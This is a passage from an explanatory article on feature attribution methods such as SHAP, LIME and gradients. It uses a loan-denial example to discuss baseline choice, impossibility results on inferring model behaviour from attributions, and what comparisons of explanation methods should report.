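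The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. On the loan model, with a reference income of £65,000 and debts of £5,000, income contributes −0.37 and debt −0.30, so a one-reason notice would name income. If the reference is instead the nearest approved applicant, who earns about £29,400 and owes £6,900, debt contributes about −0.19 and income only −0.01. The notice would then name debt, which is more useful to the rejected applicant.

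How to treat interactions is still an open question. Shapley values avoid counting the joint effect of 4 twice, but the notice doesn't report shares, so the rules don't require them to add up. The alternative, checking one factor at a time, can also miss reasons. The ranking also depends on how factors are grouped in step 1. If the lender treated credit history and credit use as a single factor, that factor would get the whole joint effect of 4 and come first.

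### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

The applicant might take a debt score of −0.30 as advice to pay off some debt. Suppose three lenders treat income the same way but penalise debt differently. All three use the same baseline applicant, who owes £5,000.

| Penalty for debt | Her debt score | Effect of paying off £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises until debt reaches £10,000, then stays at 0.30 | −0.30 | None |
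| Rises by 0.03 for each £1,000 above £5,000 | −0.30 | Credit score rises by 0.03 |
| Peaks at 0.35 for debts of £14,000, then falls to 0.30 at £15,000 | −0.30 | Credit score falls by 0.05 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a theorem about this problem that covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term. For the three lenders, completeness then fixes the debt score as the difference between the penalties at £5,000 and £15,000, regardless of the penalties for debts between those amounts.

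The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near x, such as rising or falling with debt. Any decision rule has a sensitivity, the lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and a specificity, the lowest probability of recognising the first. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

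Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. There are two main conditions:

- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

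Choosing only nearby reference cases avoids the first condition but doesn't guarantee an answer. If the output changes at a steady rate with the feature, and the reference cases are evenly spread on both sides of x, the feature's score is zero however steep the slope is.

The theorem is a worst-case guarantee about inferring local behaviour, which is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties. It doesn't contradict the claim that debt contributed −0.30 compared with the baseline, or show that SHAP does no better than chance on typical models.

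To test typical models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the feature's attribution predicted whether raising it would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

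In this test, a positive score was taken to mean that raising the feature raises the output. Even in a linear model, that is wrong for a feature below its baseline value, where a positive slope gives a negative contribution. Some of the failures may therefore come from treating contributions as slopes. But the theorem would still apply if each score were first converted to a slope by dividing it by the feature's distance from the baseline, because the theorem covers any decision rule.

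Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To learn what paying off debt would do, the lender can run the model on copies of the application with debts of £14,000, £13,000 and so on. A surrogate method also starts by collecting such outputs, but it then fits a line to them and loses detail that direct queries keep. However, direct querying takes many model runs when many features change together, and the applicant usually has no access to the model.

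### When an explanation narrows down the model

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete. By definition, the gradient predicts the effect of small enough changes to the input. How small they must be depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes, which can't be determined from its value at one point.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction and the class of functions that f belongs to. They compare the set of functions in the class that give the same prediction as f at x with the subset that also has the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels at randomly drawn points.

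Gradients are informative for linear functions with bounded coefficients. For example, many lines have an output of 5 at x = 2, but only one of them has a slope of 3. They are uninformative, however, for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Changing any such function only within a tiny interval around x can give it the required slope, so the functions with that slope can match random labels as well as the full class can.

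SHAP has the same limitation, even though it evaluates the model at points far from x. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough sample points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can match the labels at any sample of points by using leaves too small to affect the SHAP scores.

They conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability around x. That goes too far for someone who only wants to know how much a feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP also counts as uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although its scores for those models correctly give each feature's contribution relative to the average. The result does rule out using those scores to infer how such a model treats other inputs.

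Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation to the gradient, so a very narrow surrogate has the gradient's weakness. A surrogate fitted to a wider region can be more informative, depending on what is known about its error. If the developer guarantees that the surrogate g is within 0.01 of the model f everywhere in a stated region, that rules out every function that differs from g by more than 0.01 anywhere in the region. A low average error is a much weaker constraint, because a sufficiently flexible function can have narrow spikes at any finite set of points and barely change the average. LIME's R² is based on an average of this kind, measured on a sample.

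### What a fair comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they present as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. Several items also apply to comparisons with surrogates. The last three rows of the table are not on the checklist; they follow from the problems with units, chance and optimisation described above.

| What to report | On the checklist? |
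|---|---|
| The output explained, and what counts as a feature | Yes |
| The baseline or reference distribution | Yes |
| How the explanation method removes or alters features, including its perturbation distribution | Yes |
| Sample sizes, random seeds and variation between runs | Yes |
| At least one faithfulness or stability metric of each kind | Yes |
| Any conversion between slopes and contributions, and the intercept | No |
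| The metric's score for a random explanation | No |
| The metric's score for an explanation optimised for it | No |

Evaluators comparing explanations also need to report the metric's perturbation distribution, because they can fully describe the samples used to fit LIME and still test LIME on very different ones.

One of the checklist's illustrations shows why the extra items matter. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP on a credit-risk model, using normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Infidelity under noise requires slopes, but SHAP returns contributions, and the illustration mentions no conversion. The number is also hard to judge on its own. If a model's output rose by 1 for each unit increase in a single feature, an explanation that scored every feature zero would have an infidelity of 0.1² = 0.01, slightly better than 0.012.

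A faithfulness score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of a random explanation and an optimised one. In Zhou and Shah's film-review test, LIME scored 90% of the way from random rankings to the optimised search, and SHAP scored 80% of the way. Pereira and colleagues' near tie on selectivity is hard to interpret because it lacks these reference scores.
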